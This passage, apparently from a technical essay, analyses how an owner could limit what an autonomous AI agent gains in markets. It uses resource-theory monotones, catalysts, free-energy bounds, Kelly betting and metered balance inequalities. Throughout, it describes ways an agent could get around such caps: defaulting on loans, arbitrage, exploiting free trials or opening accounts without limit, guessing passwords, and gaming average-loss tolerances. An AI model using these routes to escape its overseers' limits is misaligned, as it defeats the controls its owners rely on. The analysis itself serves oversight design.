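**Parties with aims.** A customer who buys a report if it costs less than $12 is neither honest nor malicious in the framework's sense. An earlier version of the paper, *Categorical composable cryptography* (2021), allows for attackers who have limited computing power or can't coordinate with each other, but these are limits on ability, not aims. Aims also fit poorly with the definition of an attack model, which requires any attack on two successive steps to split into an attack on each step. For example, a provider might sell GPU-hours at a $1 loss to win a later contract worth $3. It would accept the two deals together but not the first alone. This problem doesn't arise in Endriss and colleagues' model, because its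 agents judge each deal separately.

In Broadbent and Karvonen's main setting, the number of parties and the number of rounds are fixed in advance. But in trade both can vary, because customers come and go and bargaining continues until someone agrees or gives up.

Under the basic definition, a protocol is either secure or insecure, and the approximate versions measure how far its behavior is from the ideal. Neither measures how many dollars an attacker can gain. An owner would need monotones for that, and Broadbent and Karvonen say that the ones relevant to cryptography are not yet fully understood.

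Other researchers add aims to the model by giving attackers something to maximize. The survey *SoK* (2019) describes *rational protocol design*, in which a protocol counts as secure if an attacker has no incentive to deviate from it. One drawback, the survey notes, is that this approach leaves out irrational attackers, although defenders often don't know an attacker's motives. *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains* (2025) builds protocols for self-interested parties out of smaller ones and studies the equilibria of the combined game. Because such results predict what rational parties will do, a cap that relied on them would fail if the agent behaved irrationally, whereas a cap based on a monotone would still hold.

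Research on blockchain trading comes closest to what an owner needs because it measures gains and losses in money and assumes nothing about the adversary's motives. *A theoretical basis for MEV* (2023) defines the most that a given group can gain. It also defines a universal version, which applies to anyone who has or can buy the necessary tokens. An owner needs the first version because some customers may deal only with an agent they already know.

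Bartoletti and colleagues measure the largest loss that adversaries can inflict on a chosen set of contracts. They developed the measure partly because an earlier test of whether a contract was safe to add to a blockchain used only the total that adversaries could extract from the whole system. Suppose adversaries can take $100 from existing contracts, and someone adds a contract that holds $100. If robbing the new contract removes the opportunity to rob the old ones, the total stays at $100 and the new contract passes the test, even though it can lose everything. An owner who uses a joint monotone to limit one member makes the same mistake.

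Under their replacement, a new contract passes if access to the other contracts doesn't let adversaries inflict a larger loss on it. The insurer's contract fails if it is vulnerable only because the agent can trade with the pool. A contract that gives its whole balance to anyone who asks would pass, because it loses the same amount with or without the other contracts. A contract that passes can therefore lose a lot, so an owner who wants to cap an agent's gains still has to calculate the loss.

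To apply this approach to the example agent, a modeler would have to add production, since the 2025 model has no operation like turning GPU-hours into reports. The modeler would also need a substitute for the contracts' code, because customers, suppliers and other AI agents don't come with a program the modeler can read. A smart contract's code determines how it responds to every possible message, so a modeler can list everything an adversary could get from it.

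## Credit, reputation and know-how

An agent can also use things it doesn't own. It might borrow money, log in with a colleague's password, or win a customer through another company's recommendation. If it returns what it borrowed in the same condition, the lender loses nothing, yet the agent may have done something it could not have done alone.

### A loan repaid in full

Coecke and colleagues call a bundle c a *catalyst* for converting a into b if the agent cannot convert a into b but can convert a + c into b + c.

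When the client pays $9 per report, an agent with nothing is below the $6 threshold for starting. With a $6 loan, it can buy two GPU-hours, write a report, sell it for $9, repay the $6 and keep $3. In the notation above, a is nothing, b is $3 and c is $6. The agent still can't afford two GPU-hours, but if it repeats the cycle with a second $6 loan, it ends up with $6, enough to continue without borrowing. The lender can then lend the same $6 to another agent.

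If the lender wants $7 back, the agent keeps only $2 from each loan and needs three loans to reach $6. The $6 is then no longer a catalyst, because the lender ends up with more than it lent. The agent has sold a promise of $7 for $6, which is an ordinary trade, and the two parties have split the $3 profit.

To price such promises, the modeler has to allow negative prices. *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids* adds to every good x an object −x, which represents owing x to a bank. If a dollar has a price of 1, the promise of $7 can have any price from −7 to −6. At −6.50, for instance, borrowing $6 changes the agent's total by 6 − 6.50 = −0.50, and repaying $7 changes it by −7 + 6.50 = −0.50. This range is like the gap between a GPU-hour's buying and selling prices. Without interest, a debt of $6 must have a price of exactly −6.

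Additive monotones still hold when the agent uses catalysts. If a + c → b + c, then M(a) + M(c) ≥ M(b) + M(c), and subtracting M(c) gives M(a) ≥ M(b). A loan can therefore help an agent reach an additive limit but not exceed it. For example, if the client pays $6 per report and the marketplace pays $2.50 per GPU-hour, an agent with one GPU-hour and no money can get only $2.50 without borrowing. With a $3 loan it can buy a second GPU-hour, sell a report for $6, repay the loan and keep $3, which is the limit set by the prices (1, 3, 6). The threshold monotone from the $9 market isn't additive, and a single loan can violate it.

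Credit does change what the additive limit means, however. When reports sold for $5.50, the example agent could never hold more than $127.50. If someone lends it $1,000, it holds $1,100, and the $127.50 now limits only what it has left after paying its debts. Before repaying the loan, it could use the $1,100 to move the price in a small market, as in the insurance trick.

The argument also assumes that the agent repays its debts. A flash loan can't go unpaid, because the blockchain cancels the whole transaction unless the borrower repays, but an agent with a slower loan can spend the money and default. If the agent can take out $6 loans without limit and default on them, a debt's price must meet two conditions. It must be at most −6 times the price of a dollar, so that borrowing doesn't raise the total, and at least 0, so that defaulting doesn't raise it. Both conditions can hold only if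 the price of a dollar is zero, and then the total doesn't limit how many dollars the agent can get.

### When borrowing cannot help

Coecke and colleagues prove that catalysis is impossible in any resource theory with two particular properties. They call two bundles equivalent if each can be converted into the other.

- The theory is *non-interacting*: if a → b₁ + b₂, then a is equivalent to some a₁ + a₂ with a₁ → b₁ and a₂ → b₂. An agent that can make two things together can divide its materials and make each one separately.
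- The theory is *quantity-like*: if a₁ + a₂ is equivalent to b₁ + b₂, and a₁ → b₁, then b₂ → a₂. If two totals are worth the same and one part of the first is worth at least as much as one part of the second, the remaining part of the first can't be worth more than the remaining part of the second.

To prove this, suppose a + c → b + c. By the first property, a + c is equivalent to some a₁ + a₂ with a₁ → b and a₂ → c. Since a₂ → c, the second property gives a → a₁. The agent can therefore go from a to b through a₁ without borrowing c.

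With only its two original operations, discarding goods and writing reports, the example agent has both properties, and borrowing doesn't help it. The $9 market is not quantity-like. In that market, $6 and $9 are equivalent because the agent can turn $6 into $9 and can discard $3 to get back to $6. But removing $6 from each leaves nothing and $3, which are not equivalent.

Coecke and colleagues compare their theory of apples and bananas with one of proficiency to show how much depends on the way goods combine. In the second theory, a bundle is a pair of levels, such as 3 in arithmetic and 4 in biology, and the only conversion is losing proficiency. Amounts of food add up, but two people's combined proficiency in a subject is that of the better one, so a second expert at the same level adds nothing. Borrowing food doesn't relieve hunger if one has to give it back, whereas an expert can teach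 without losing expertise. Coecke and colleagues call a theory *quality-like* if two copies of anything are equivalent to one.

Money behaves much like food, although a threshold like the one in the $9 market can still make it a catalyst. Skill behaves much like proficiency, and so do most credentials, since a second copy of a license or password doesn't let the agent do anything new. Single-use approval codes are credentials that behave like food. Reputation is harder to classify. If a company recommends the agent to a customer and the agent delivers, the company keeps its reputation, which has acted as a catalyst. If the agent takes the customer's money and disappears, the company loses part of its reputation, so the conversion has used up a good. Reputation also partly adds up, since two references may persuade a customer whom one would not.

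For quality-like goods, Coecke and colleagues suggest monotones that assign two combined bundles the higher of their individual values. An owner might use one to record the highest access level among the agent's passwords. Unlike an additive monotone, it can miss what the agent gains by borrowing. If an agent with level 1 access borrows a level 3 password, the combined value of its own passwords and the borrowed one is already 3, and it stays at 3 if the agent gains level 3 access of its own.

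### Goods that anyone can copy

An agent that borrows a piece of code can return the original and keep a copy. If copying is a free operation, so that x → x + x, then any additive monotone M satisfies M(x) ≥ 2M(x), and M(x) can't be positive. If the agent can also discard x for free, M(x) can't be negative either, so it must be zero. Coecke and colleagues prove a related result, that in a quantity-like theory the agent can copy something only if it can also produce it from nothing.

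The example agent's reports may be copyable too, since a report is usually a file. If the client will buy any number of copies at $9 each, the agent can write one report and keep selling it. A report's price must then be zero, so a dollar's price must be zero as well.

Limited demand again limits how much money the agent can reach. With 40 customers who each buy one report, an agent that started with $60 could reach $180 when it had to write every report separately. If it can sell copies, a dollar has a price of 1, a report 0 and an unserved customer 9, which gives a limit of 60 + 9·40 = $420. The agent can reach only $414, because it has to spend $6 on the first report. No additive monotone can include this $6, because it would have to assign a value to the first copy and none to the rest.

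A budget therefore can't usefully count copies of code, data or written instructions. It can count the scarce things an agent needs to profit from them, such as customers or the computing time to run a program. An owner could also record whether the agent has a copy, which is a monotone with the values 0 and 1. This works only if nobody who has the file ever lends it. A password is easier to control than other information because its issuer can change it and make every copy useless.

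Most catalysts in quantum theory don't spread in this way. Son (2025) finds in *Quantum Qomrades* that their power usually depends on being tailored to the borrower's starting state. In a broad class of theories, a catalyst that works for any starting state makes nothing new possible. Where such a catalyst does help, Son proves it is equivalent to one that distributes its resource to other systems without changing its own state. A $6 loan needs no tailoring, since it helps any agent that is too poor to start in the $9 market.

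### Catalysts that come back slightly worn

Real lenders rarely get things back in exactly the same condition, and physicists have found that allowing even a tiny amount of wear can remove every limit on what the borrower can do. *The second laws of quantum thermodynamics* (Brandão, Horodecki and colleagues, 2013) studies this for an agent that has a heat bath and may borrow any device, such as an engine, but must return it.

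The first case is exact return, in which the agent must give back a borrowed system unchanged. In a simplified setting where all states have the same energy, an agent that borrows nothing can convert one list of probabilities into another of the same length exactly when, for every k, the k largest entries of the first add up to at least as much as those of the second. The list (50%, 25%, 25%, 0%) can't become (40%, 40%, 10%, 10%), because its two largest entries add up to 75% and the target's add up to 80%. If the agent borrows a system with probabilities of 60% and 40%, it can make the conversion and return the system unchanged.

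The condition on the k largest entries therefore doesn't limit an agent that can borrow. Brandão and colleagues replace it with a family of monotones, the free energies F_α, one for every α ≥ 0. The ordinary free energy, average energy minus kT times entropy, is F_1. The free energies of independent systems add, so the catalyst's contribution cancels, as it does for any additive monotone. The family is also complete for states without superpositions of different energies.

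What happens with inexact return depends on how the lender measures the error:

| What the lender accepts | What still limits the agent |
|---|---|
| any change that a small amount of work could repair | all the free energies, up to that amount of work |
| a change in the catalyst's state that is small even after multiplying by its number of particles | the ordinary free energy only |
| any change in the catalyst's state that is hard to detect, whatever its size | nothing |

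The last row uses the *trace distance*, which measures how well anyone could tell two states apart. However small a distance the lender allows, a large enough catalyst lets the agent convert any state into any other to any precision. Physicists call this *embezzling*. Van Dam and Hayden discovered it in entanglement theory, as Liu (2025) recounts in *Embezzlement as a "Self-Test" for Infinite Copies of Entangled States*.

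A purse of money shows how this is possible. Suppose an agent borrows a purse containing a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,000,000, with every amount equally likely, and takes $1. The purse now contains between 0 and 999,999 dollars, again with every amount equally likely. Someone who knows only these two descriptions and counts the money once has at most a 50.00005% chance of correctly telling whether the agent took the dollar, but the lender is still a dollar poorer. Brandão and colleagues give a quantum version, in which the agent takes one unit of energy from a catalyst spread evenly over many energy levels.

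An auditor who had recorded the starting balance would notice the missing dollar, but could make the same mistake by setting the tolerance as a percentage. If the auditor accepts any return within 0.1% of the loan, an agent that borrows $10,000 can keep $10, and one that borrows $10 million can keep $10,000. The tolerance limits what the agent can keep only if the auditor sets it in dollars. Brandão and colleagues reach the equivalent conclusion by reasoning that a lender would want a catalyst that takes little work to restore.

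A dollar tolerance also has to apply to the total across all loans. If each lender overlooks one cent, every loan can raise an additive monotone by one cent, and a million loans can raise it by $10,000. Brandão and colleagues note that someone who lends a catalyst many times may care only about how much work it takes on average to restore it, in which case the ordinary free energy alone determines what is possible. A lender with many borrowers might likewise care only about average losses, but an agent that repays 99 loans and keeps the hundredth can stay within a limit on the average while gaining a great deal from one lender.

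In *Reusability of Quantum Catalysts*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate how quickly such a catalyst wears out. They point out that studying a single use makes it hard to distinguish catalysis from adding resources. In one of their procedures, the catalyst is a collection of n − 1 high-quality entangled states. In each round, the agent adds its own noisy state, shuffles all n and takes one at random. The chance of taking a high-quality state in round r is ((n − 1)/n)ʳ, because each exchange leaves the collection slightly worse on average.

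Ma and colleagues measure quality by fidelity, which is 1 for a perfect state. Suppose the catalyst contains 99 states with a fidelity of 0.99, the agent's states have a fidelity of 0.60, and an improvement of 0.10 or less isn't worth having. Their formula then gives 135 useful rounds. The improvement in the first round is about 0.39, so inspecting the catalyst after one use would reveal very little of the eventual loss.

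A catalyst can change without wearing out. In *Flexible Catalysis*, Weisz and Strelchuk (2025) let the agent return a different object, as long as it can also catalyze the same conversion and leave another such catalyst behind. In the $9 market, a lender could accept two GPU-hours instead of the $6, because the next borrower can write a report with them. Weisz and Strelchuk prove that this flexibility makes new conversions possible under some sets of free operations, including one in which each party can perform only reversible operations in its own laboratory. For LOCC, they show only that it lets the agent do more with the same catalysts.

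Additive monotones with non-negative prices are still monotones after this change too. Suppose the agent starts with a catalyst c and converts a into b n times. The total value of the b's can exceed that of the a's by at most M(c), so M(b) can exceed M(a) by at most M(c)/n. The agent can repeat the conversion as often as it likes, so M(b) can't be greater than M(a).

### Choosing how to model borrowing

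The modeler can put catalysts inside the boundary by adding whatever the agent could borrow to its starting bundle. If lenders would advance the example agent up to $200 in total, it starts with $300 and 10 GPU-hours. In the market where reports sell for $5.50, its limit rises from $127.50 to $327.50. This limit covers everything the agent has at any moment, even if it never repays. For know-how, one copy in the starting bundle is enough. It is hard to find out who would lend and how much, and an agent that can approach thousands of lenders may have no useful limit.

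Forbidding catalysts keeps limits like the $6 threshold, but the modeler needs a restriction that the agent can't evade. A rule against bank loans isn't enough, because credit takes other forms. If a client pays $9 in advance, an agent with no money can buy two GPU-hours and have $3 left when it delivers the report. A provider that bills at the end of the month has the same effect, as does a free trial.

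An owner who can do neither has to rely on additive monotones, whose limits apply no matter what the agent borrows, provided that it returns everything. They limit what the agent has after repaying its debts, so they suit an owner who wants to cap its profits, but not one who worries about what it could do with a large short-term loan. In a market where the agent can make unlimited profits, no additive monotone limits its dollars, and the owner has to go back to restricting what the agent can borrow.

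## An environment that nobody controls

A modeler can name the agent's customers, suppliers and lenders and estimate what each might give up, but the rest of the internet is too large to describe this way. Physicists have a similar problem, because a system in a laboratory exchanges heat with the air, the walls and everything beyond them. They usually assume the surroundings are a single heat bath in equilibrium at a fixed temperature T, which an agent can use for free.

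### Free energy and a second bath

When there is only one bath, physicists can use a system's *free energy*, F = E − TS, to put an upper limit on the work an agent can extract from the system. Here E is the system's energy, S is its entropy (a measure of disorder) and T is the bath's temperature, not the system's.

Suppose the system draws heat Q from the bath and delivers work W to a battery. Its energy changes by Q − W. The bath loses entropy Q/T, so the system must gain at least that much, because total entropy can't fall. The system's free energy therefore changes by at most

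Q − W − T(Q/T) = −W.

The agent can't get more work than the free energy the system loses. If the battery is part of the agent's holdings, the total free energy of those holdings is a monotone.

The bath does no harm because its heat adds no free energy. Free energy is energy minus T times entropy, where T is the bath's temperature, so heat Q from the bath adds Q − T(Q/T) = 0. Heat from a second bath at temperature T′ adds Q(1 − T/T′), which is zero only if the temperatures are equal. If the first bath is at 300 K and the second at 400 K, 100 joules of heat from the hotter one add 25 joules of free energy, all of which an ideal engine can turn into work. The engine takes 100 joules and 0.25 joules per kelvin of entropy from the hot bath, passes 75 joules and the same entropy to the cold one, and outputs the remaining 25 joules as work. If both baths are free, the agent can repeat this forever.

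*Beyond heat baths* (Yunger Halpern and Renes, 2016) therefore gives each kind of bath its own resource theory. For a bath that exchanges particles as well as heat, the free energy becomes E − TS − μN, where N is the number of particles and μ is the chemical potential, which acts as an energy per particle. It proves that here too, making any non-equilibrium state free would remove every limit.

A limited source of heat adds only a finite amount to the work an agent can do. Suppose a metal block at 400 K releases 1,000 joules for each kelvin it cools. Cooling it to 300 K releases 100,000 joules of heat, but an ideal engine gets only about 13,700 joules of work, because it converts a smaller share of the heat into work as the block cools. The modeler can add 13,700 joules to the agent's starting free energy, and the limit remains valid.

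For the example agent, the cloud provider that sells GPU-hours at $3 acts like the first bath. At the prices (1, 3, 6) for dollars, GPU-hours and reports, each purchase swaps $3 for something worth 3, so even an unlimited supply leaves the agent's total value unchanged. In general, an environment is harmless to an additive monotone only if the agent can take nothing from it that is worth more, at the model's prices, than what the agent gives up in return.

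Physicists have reason to expect a heat bath to be in equilibrium, because systems in contact reach equilibrium by themselves. Market prices also tend to even out, but largely because traders profit from the differences, and the agent may be one of those traders. It may also find things it can take for free, or know something that prices don't reflect.

### Prices that differ between places and times

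Suppose a GPU-hour costs $3 in one region and sells for $4 in another. An agent that buys in the first region and sells in the second keeps $1 of every $4 it receives, the same 25% as the engine. If neither price ever changes, no additive monotone limits how many dollars the agent can accumulate.

If the two markets are small, the agent's own trades close the price gap. Suppose each region has an automated pool like the one in the section on trade. The first holds 100 GPU-hours and $300, and the second holds 100 GPU-hours and $400. The agent can buy 7 GPU-hours from the first pool for $22.58 and sell them to the second for $26.17, a gain of $3.59. An eighth GPU-hour would cost more than it sold for. As with the metal block, the total gain is limited, and the modeler can calculate it and add it to the agent's starting total.

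Price differences over time are harder to find because prices can be consistent at every moment. Suppose that at night the provider charges $2 per GPU-hour and the marketplace pays $1.50, while during the day the provider charges $3 and the marketplace pays $2.50. The agent can't profit by trading only at night or only during the day. But if it can store GPU-hours, it can buy them at night for $2, sell them the next day for $2.50 and increase its money by about 25% a day. After ten days, an agent that started with $100 would have more than $900.

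Even if the provider made GPU-hours expire within the hour, the agent could still write reports at night for $4 each and sell them to a client the next day for $5.50, making a profit of $1.50 on each. To rule out such profits, the modeler has to consider every good that keeps its value overnight. The inclusion rule allows the modeler to instead list every purchase at the lowest price the agent will ever face and every sale at the highest, but this requires knowing how far prices could move.

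How much an agent can earn by selling its resources depends on how long it can wait as well as on the average price. Suppose the marketplace pays either $2 or $3 per GPU-hour each day, with equal probability. An agent that must sell ten GPU-hours today gets $25 on average. If it can wait one day when the price is $2, it averages $27.50, and if it can wait indefinitely, it can almost always get $30.

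*Thermodynamics of Gambling Demons* (2020) describes a physical version of this strategy. Its "demon" spends work on a system, observes the response, and decides only when to stop. Unlike Maxwell's demon, it doesn't control how the system behaves. Under some stopping rules, the demon gains more free energy on average than the work it spends, which the standard second law forbids. The paper derives separate bounds for such strategies. An owner who wants a limit that holds in every run should value the ten GPU-hours at $30.

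### Things that are unowned, unguarded or given away

The surplus bound for trade relied on partners refusing deals that would leave them worse off, but nobody refuses when the agent takes something that has no owner or that its owner isn't watching. The surroundings of a physical system can contain such things too. A lump of coal next to the apparatus is far from equilibrium with the oxygen in the air, so the agent could burn it for work, but a model with a single heat bath would leave it out.

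If the agent can get unlimited GPU-hours for free and a client pays for reports, all three prices must be zero, so no additive limit on dollars remains.

A limited supply of free resources raises the limit on the agent's dollars but doesn't remove it. Suppose 20 websites each offer new users 5 free GPU-hours, and the client pays $5.50 per report. The lowest limit on the agent's dollars, $127.50, came from the prices (1, 2.75, 5.50). At those prices, a GPU-hour is worth $2.75 and each free trial is worth $13.75, so the 20 trials raise the limit by $275 to $402.50. The agent can reach this limit by writing 55 reports. If one new website makes the same offer each day, the limit rises by $13.75 a day. If the agent can open new accounts without restriction, there is no limit on its dollars.

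The calculation is easy once someone has counted the offers, but counting them is hard because nobody keeps a list of every free trial, idle computer and leaked password on the internet. Donations from strangers are just as hard to count. A modeler can look up what a known client could afford to give, but anyone could send money to an agent with a public payment address.

A guard can make a valuable thing harmless if getting past it costs more than the thing is worth. Suppose an account holds $500, and each attempt to guess its password uses 1 GPU-hour and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. At $3 per GPU-hour, the agent would spend $3,000 on average to get $500. If GPU-hours fell to 30 cents, it would spend only $300, and the password would no longer protect the account. An owner who relies on other people's guards therefore has to recheck them whenever computing gets cheaper or the agent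 gets better at guessing.

Even at $3 per guess, the guard protects the account only on average, because the agent might guess correctly on its first attempt and gain $497. To set a limit that holds in every run, the modeler has to add the full $500 to what the agent could obtain, unless the account locks after a few wrong guesses and the owner accepts the small remaining risk.

### What the agent knows

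Information can make the agent richer even if everyone faces the same prices and nothing is left unguarded. Suppose a bookmaker offers even odds on coin tosses, so a winning bet returns twice the stake. An agent that knows only that the coin is fair can win by luck, so no monotone limits its dollars in every run. But its expected number of dollars can't rise, so if it starts with $100 and makes only such bets, without borrowing, it has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching $1,000.

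Now suppose the agent knows that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, while the bookmaker still offers even odds. If the agent bets a fraction f of its money on heads each time, its long-run growth rate, measured in doublings per bet, is

G = 0.6 log₂(1 + f) + 0.4 log₂(1 − f).

In J. L. Kelly's 1956 theory of betting, the best fraction to bet is the one that maximizes this rate, which here is 20%. The rate is then about 0.029, so the agent's money doubles roughly every 34 bets and typically reaches ten times its starting value after about 114. If the agent bets 40%, the growth rate is slightly negative, and if it always bets everything, it has less than a 1% chance of still having money after ten bets.

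The rate of 0.029 also equals the information, in bits, that separates the agent's 60% from the bookmaker's 50%. *Analogy Between Gambling and Measurement-Based Work Extraction* (2014) connects Kelly's result with engines that run on measurements. In both cases, the extra gain from a measurement equals the mutual information between the measurement and the unknown state, in suitable units.

The simplest such engine is a box with one gas particle inside, kept in contact with a bath at temperature T. The agent puts a partition in the middle, measures which half the particle is in, and lets the particle push the partition toward the empty half. If the measurement is perfect, the agent can let the partition move all the way and gain kT ln 2 of work, which is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K.

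If the measurement is right only 60% of the time, moving the partition all the way would be like betting everything on the coin. The agent should stop when the side that probably contains the particle fills 60% of the box. It gains about 0.18kT when the measurement is right and loses about 0.22kT when it is wrong, for an average gain of 0.020kT. This equals 0.029 × kT ln 2, so the engine yields 0.029 bits, the same as the coin.

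| | Betting on the coin | One-particle engine |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent knows | heads has a 60% chance | the particle has a 60% chance of being in one half |
| Best strategy | put 60% of its money on heads and 40% on tails | expand the likely half to 60% of the box |
| Average gain | 0.029 doublings per bet | 0.029 × kT ln 2 per measurement |

(At even odds, putting 60% on heads and 40% on tails has the same result as betting 20% on heads and keeping the rest.)

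*Adversarial Thermodynamics* (2025) matches Kelly betting with a way to extract work without a demon that measures the system and responds. The paper also notes an important difference, that wealth multiplies in Kelly's problem. One bit is worth the same amount of work however much energy the agent already has, but it has no fixed price in dollars because its value depends on the agent's wealth. With perfect information about an even bet, an agent with $100 gains $100, and an agent with $1 million gains $1 million.

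Landauer and Bennett showed that the second law holds once the model includes the agent's memory, as Scandolo (2018) explains in *Information-Theoretic Foundations of Thermodynamics in General Probabilistic Theories*. An agent has to store the result of each measurement, and because its memory is finite, it eventually has to erase old results. Erasing an unknown bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, so the agent can't keep extracting work without using work to erase its memory.

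For an agent in a market, this cost is negligible. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit at 300 K costs about 10⁻²⁸ dollars, while the agent might have earned $100 by using that bit. Including the agent's memory in the model therefore doesn't restore a useful limit on its money.

Wrong information can be costly, however. Qian generalizes Kelly's result and writes the growth rate as

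G = D(q‖r) − D(q‖p),

where q is the actual probabilities, r is the probabilities implied by the odds, and p is what the agent believes. D is the relative entropy, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and positive when they differ. Suppose the agent believes that heads has an 80% chance when it actually has a 60% chance. It will bet 60% of its money each time, and the formula gives 0.029 − 0.151 = −0.122, so its money halves about every eight bets.

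Qian tested the theory on language models with up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models answered questions that involved classification, reasoning, following a sequence of steps, and writing code. Qian calculated how fast a gambler's money would grow if the gambler saw a model's responses and then bet on what the correct answers were. Across 42 combinations of model and task, this growth rate rose by about 0.95 for each unit of mutual information between the responses and the correct answers, close to the predicted 1.

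These tests are weak evidence about what an agent could earn, because no model placed a bet. Qian acknowledges that the equality is an arithmetic identity on the data used to calibrate the gambler, so the tests mainly show that the calibration carried over to new questions. In a later experiment, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, competed in a market. In four of five setups, the outcome followed how much each agent knew. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Qian says nobody has independently replicated the results.

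In earlier versions of the paper, Qian wrongly claimed that the combined growth rates of several agents couldn't exceed the information they had jointly. Outside reviewers pointed out that two agents with separate budgets and the same perfect information can both grow at the maximum rate, so one piece of information can benefit every agent that receives it.

If an owner doesn't know how well informed an agent is, they can assume it knows everything and limit its bets. If the agent can make only 20 bets of at most $10 each, at even odds, it can't win more than $200.

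### Thermodynamic theories of economies

An owner might be able to calculate how much an agent could extract from its surroundings, without listing every trade, if markets had an equivalent of free energy. *Classical thermodynamics and economic general equilibrium theory* (Smith and Foley, 2008) shows that one exists for *quasi-linear* economies, where each person's utility is the amount of money they have plus a value that depends only on their other goods. An extra dollar is therefore worth the same to everyone, and getting richer doesn't change what anyone would pay for a GPU-hour.

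Suppose two people each value g GPU-hours at 30 ln g dollars. One has 16 GPU-hours and would sell a little of that time at about $1.88 per GPU-hour. The other has 4 and would buy a little more at about $7.50. An outside trader can buy 6 GPU-hours from the first, a little at a time, for as little as $14.10 in total, and sell them to the second for as much as $27.49. Each person then has 10 GPU-hours and would trade at $3 per GPU-hour, so the trader can gain nothing more. The trader's maximum profit, $13.39, is the economic counterpart of free energy.

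If the two people had first traded with each other, they would have kept the $13.39 of value themselves. Smith and Foley show that the trader's profit plus the increase in everyone else's utility is the same however people divide such gains. This total is the surplus from the section on trade, so for a quasi-linear economy, the surplus bound is also a free-energy bound. If people can also exchange one of their goods for money on a world market at a fixed price, that price corresponds to the bath's temperature.

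The correspondence weakens when wealth affects what people buy. In a *Gorman economy*, where everyone spends an extra dollar in the same way, the final prices still don't depend on the order of trades, but the counterpart of entropy depends on who belongs to the economy and what they start with. In more general economies, even the final prices can depend on the order of trades. The most an outsider could extract is still a monotone, by Gonda and Spekkens's construction, but a modeler can't calculate it just by adding up a separate figure for each person.

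Paul Samuelson, who used methods from thermodynamics in his own economics, accepted that the two fields share some mathematics but saw no reason for an economy to obey laws like those of thermodynamics. Smith and Foley agree that many earlier analogies were faulty. Irving Fisher, for example, compared a person to a single particle but gave that person properties, such as entropy, that belong to a whole system. Another author invented a counterpart of temperature that nobody could measure. Smith and Foley take no position on whether their own theory describes real economies well.

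Later theories disagree about which economic quantities correspond to which thermodynamic ones. *Thermodynamics Formulation of Economics* (2020) treats temperature as average personal wealth. *Economic thermodynamics* (2021) treats the quantity of goods as volume and derives a free energy that falls to a minimum at market equilibrium. Chater and MacKay (2024), in *Thermal Macroeconomics*, match money with energy, whereas Smith and Foley match a flow of money with the entropy that heat carries.

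Chater and MacKay try to answer Samuelson by deriving economic entropy from axioms about which changes an economy can undergo. In their theory, entropy measures the utility of a whole economy, and temperature is high where an extra dollar adds little utility. The total entropy of several economies can't fall, and a trader can make money from a difference in temperature between economies.

For example, suppose two economies have $400 and $100, and the entropy of each is the natural logarithm of its money. If nothing else changes, a trader can remove at most $100, leaving $200 in each, because ln 200 + ln 200 = ln 400 + ln 100. The richer economy loses utility, which the theory allows as long as total entropy doesn't fall. This limit is looser than one based on partners who refuse to lose utility.

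Chater and MacKay leave production and finance for later work, so their theory doesn't yet cover an agent that writes reports or borrows money. They also assume that an economy can be divided into smaller parts with the same properties, which a single large company can prevent. To set a cap using either theory, an owner would still have to measure how the people around the agent value money and goods. The cap would cover only what the agent could gain by trading with those people, not what it could gain from an unlocked account or a free trial.

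## Counting what crosses the agent's boundary

An owner who can't list every free trial, careless customer and idle computer on the internet may still be able to count what reaches the agent. This changes the guarantee. A monotone limits the agent to the value it starts with, whereas a *balance inequality* also allows for whatever the owner measured coming in:

value at the end ≤ value at the start + value measured coming in.

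The owner no longer has to know why anyone paid, because the meter counts money from sales, tips, loans and fraud in the same way. The hard part is building a meter that nothing of value can bypass.

### Stored energy and supplied energy

Control engineers have used inequalities of this form since 1972, when Jan Willems published two papers on *dissipative systems*. A system such as an electric circuit has an internal state x and exchanges energy with its surroundings through known connections. The *supply rate* is the rate at which energy comes in through those connections, and it is negative when energy flows out. For a circuit, it is voltage times current. The system is dissipative if someone can assign each state a number S(x), never negative, that rises by no more than the energy supplied:

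S(state at the end) − S(state at the start) ≤ total supply in between.

Willems called S a *storage function*. *From time series to dissipativity of linear systems with dynamic supply rates* (2026) gives a version for separate time steps, which suits a daily account. It also explains that the inequality means the system cannot create energy internally.

The review *Dissipativity, reciprocity and passive network synthesis* (2021) describes Willems's theory as extending Lyapunov's methods from isolated systems to open ones. Lyapunov's methods rely on a quantity that, much like a monotone, can't rise while a system is left to itself. A storage function is a monotone if nothing comes in from outside.

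Willems also worked out how much S can vary. The *available storage* of a state is the most energy anyone can extract from the system starting there. The *required supply* is the least energy needed to bring the system to that state from a state of minimum storage. As *On Port-Hamiltonian Formulation of Hysteretic Energy Storage Elements* (2026) explains, the available storage is a lower bound on every storage function, and the required supply is an upper bound, though it may need a constant added. A storage function exists exactly when the available storage of every state is finite.

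The example agent's prices follow the same pattern. Suppose it can buy a GPU-hour for $3 and sell one for $2.50, and only money that the owner pays in or takes out counts as supply. An agent with one GPU-hour can hand over at most $2.50 to the owner, and an agent with nothing needs $3 from the owner to get one. A storage function can therefore value a GPU-hour at anything from $2.50 to $3, the same range found for additive monotones. If a client buys unlimited reports at $9 each, any agent that can afford two GPU-hours can eventually hand over any amount of money, so no storage function exists.

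The owner can fix this by also counting the agent's trades as supply. The storage function then only has to not increase when the agent uses its two original operations, discarding goods and writing reports. d + 3g + 6r meets this condition whatever the client pays. In the $9 market, where no additive monotone limits the agent's dollars, the owner can still get a limit by metering the trades.

An agent with unlimited credit has no lower bound on its stored quantity. *Dissipativity and optimal control* (2021) notes that theorists usually assume such a bound, because otherwise someone could extract an infinite amount. If the owner subtracts debts from the agent's total, the balance inequality, like an additive monotone, limits only what the agent has left after repaying them. To limit what the agent can use, the owner should count borrowed goods when they arrive and not subtract the debt.

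### A fixed gain per use

A gateway can often count transactions more easily than it can value them. Quantum resource theory has a matching bound, for operations that aren't free but that an agent can use a limited number of times. Liu and Winter (2019), in *Resource theories of quantum channels and the universal role of resource erasure*, measure such an operation N by the most that one use can raise a monotone M:

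Δ = the largest possible value of M(N(x)) − M(x), over all starting states x.

Suppose an agent uses N a total of n times and performs any free operations it likes in between. The free operations can't raise M, and each use of N raises it by at most Δ, so

M(end) ≤ M(start) + nΔ.

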